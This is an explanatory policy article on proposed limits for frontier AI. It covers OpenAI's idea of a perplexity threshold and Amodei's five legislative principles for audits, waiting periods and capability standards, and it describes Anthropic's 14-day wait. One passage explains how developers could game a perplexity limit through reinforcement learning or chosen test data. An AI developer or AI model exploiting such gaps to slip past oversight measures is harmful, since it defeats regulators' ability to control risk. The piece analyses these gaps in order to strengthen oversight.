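On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits that all developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests basing these limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gives the correct tokens probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its average loss is

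L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

OpenAI gave the logarithm of perplexity as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from about 37 per cent to 40 and then to more than 45. Over this small change, the models went from fluent conversation to the cyber and mathematical abilities of 2026. A limit on this measure would therefore have to be very precise, and nobody could be sure which new abilities lay just beyond it.

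A numerical limit would still avoid arguments about words like "significant" and let developers compare their results. But Mint's *Explained* lists difficulties that Pachocki himself raised. Developers use different test data, and perplexity doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous task. It also doesn't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, which makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity.

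A common limit would give developers a reason to exploit these gaps. A company close to the limit could stop improving its base model and focus on reinforcement learning instead, which might make the model more dangerous without changing the measured figure. It could also choose test data on which its model does badly. Independent evaluators would need to use the same data for every company and combine perplexity with tests of specific abilities.

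Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes perplexity as one possible measure of intelligence. He quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly right for controlling the pace of development but prefers it to computing power alone, because developers keep getting more from the same amount of computing power. OpenAI accepted a disadvantage by publishing its figures, because they show competitors how far it has got.

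#### From voluntary limits to law

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, and a few hours later OpenAI responded with a statement. *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accepts that competition drives progress but argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A common limit that every company had to keep would be almost the reverse of OpenAI's competitor clause, which lets the company relax its rules when a rival does.

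Amodei goes further and wants legislation, arguing that only law can ensure that companies comply widely. His five principles would apply to developers at or near the frontier:

- Developers would assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they begin using it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test and audit models, and the authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
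- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- Developers would wait roughly 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models at given levels of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, and the authorities could stop the training or deployment of those that didn't.

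The last principle would turn capability thresholds into legal requirements. In the game, a regulator's power to block a model works like the shared penalty, because a company can't profit from an early release if the regulator blocks it. Amodei would also keep companies liable for damage their carelessness causes, even if they followed the safety rules. He would let states go beyond the federal minimum in many areas.

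Anthropic is already trying a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security research if it has found internal use safe. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which research counts as safety work. An embedded evaluator could check that decision, but a company could still benefit if its safety research also produced more capable models.

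Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one it wants the law to impose on everyone. This is how a company would behave if it were willing to accept some delay alone, but much more if its rivals had to wait too. An American law would still not reach every developer, which is why Amodei's September plan also called for cooperation with China.
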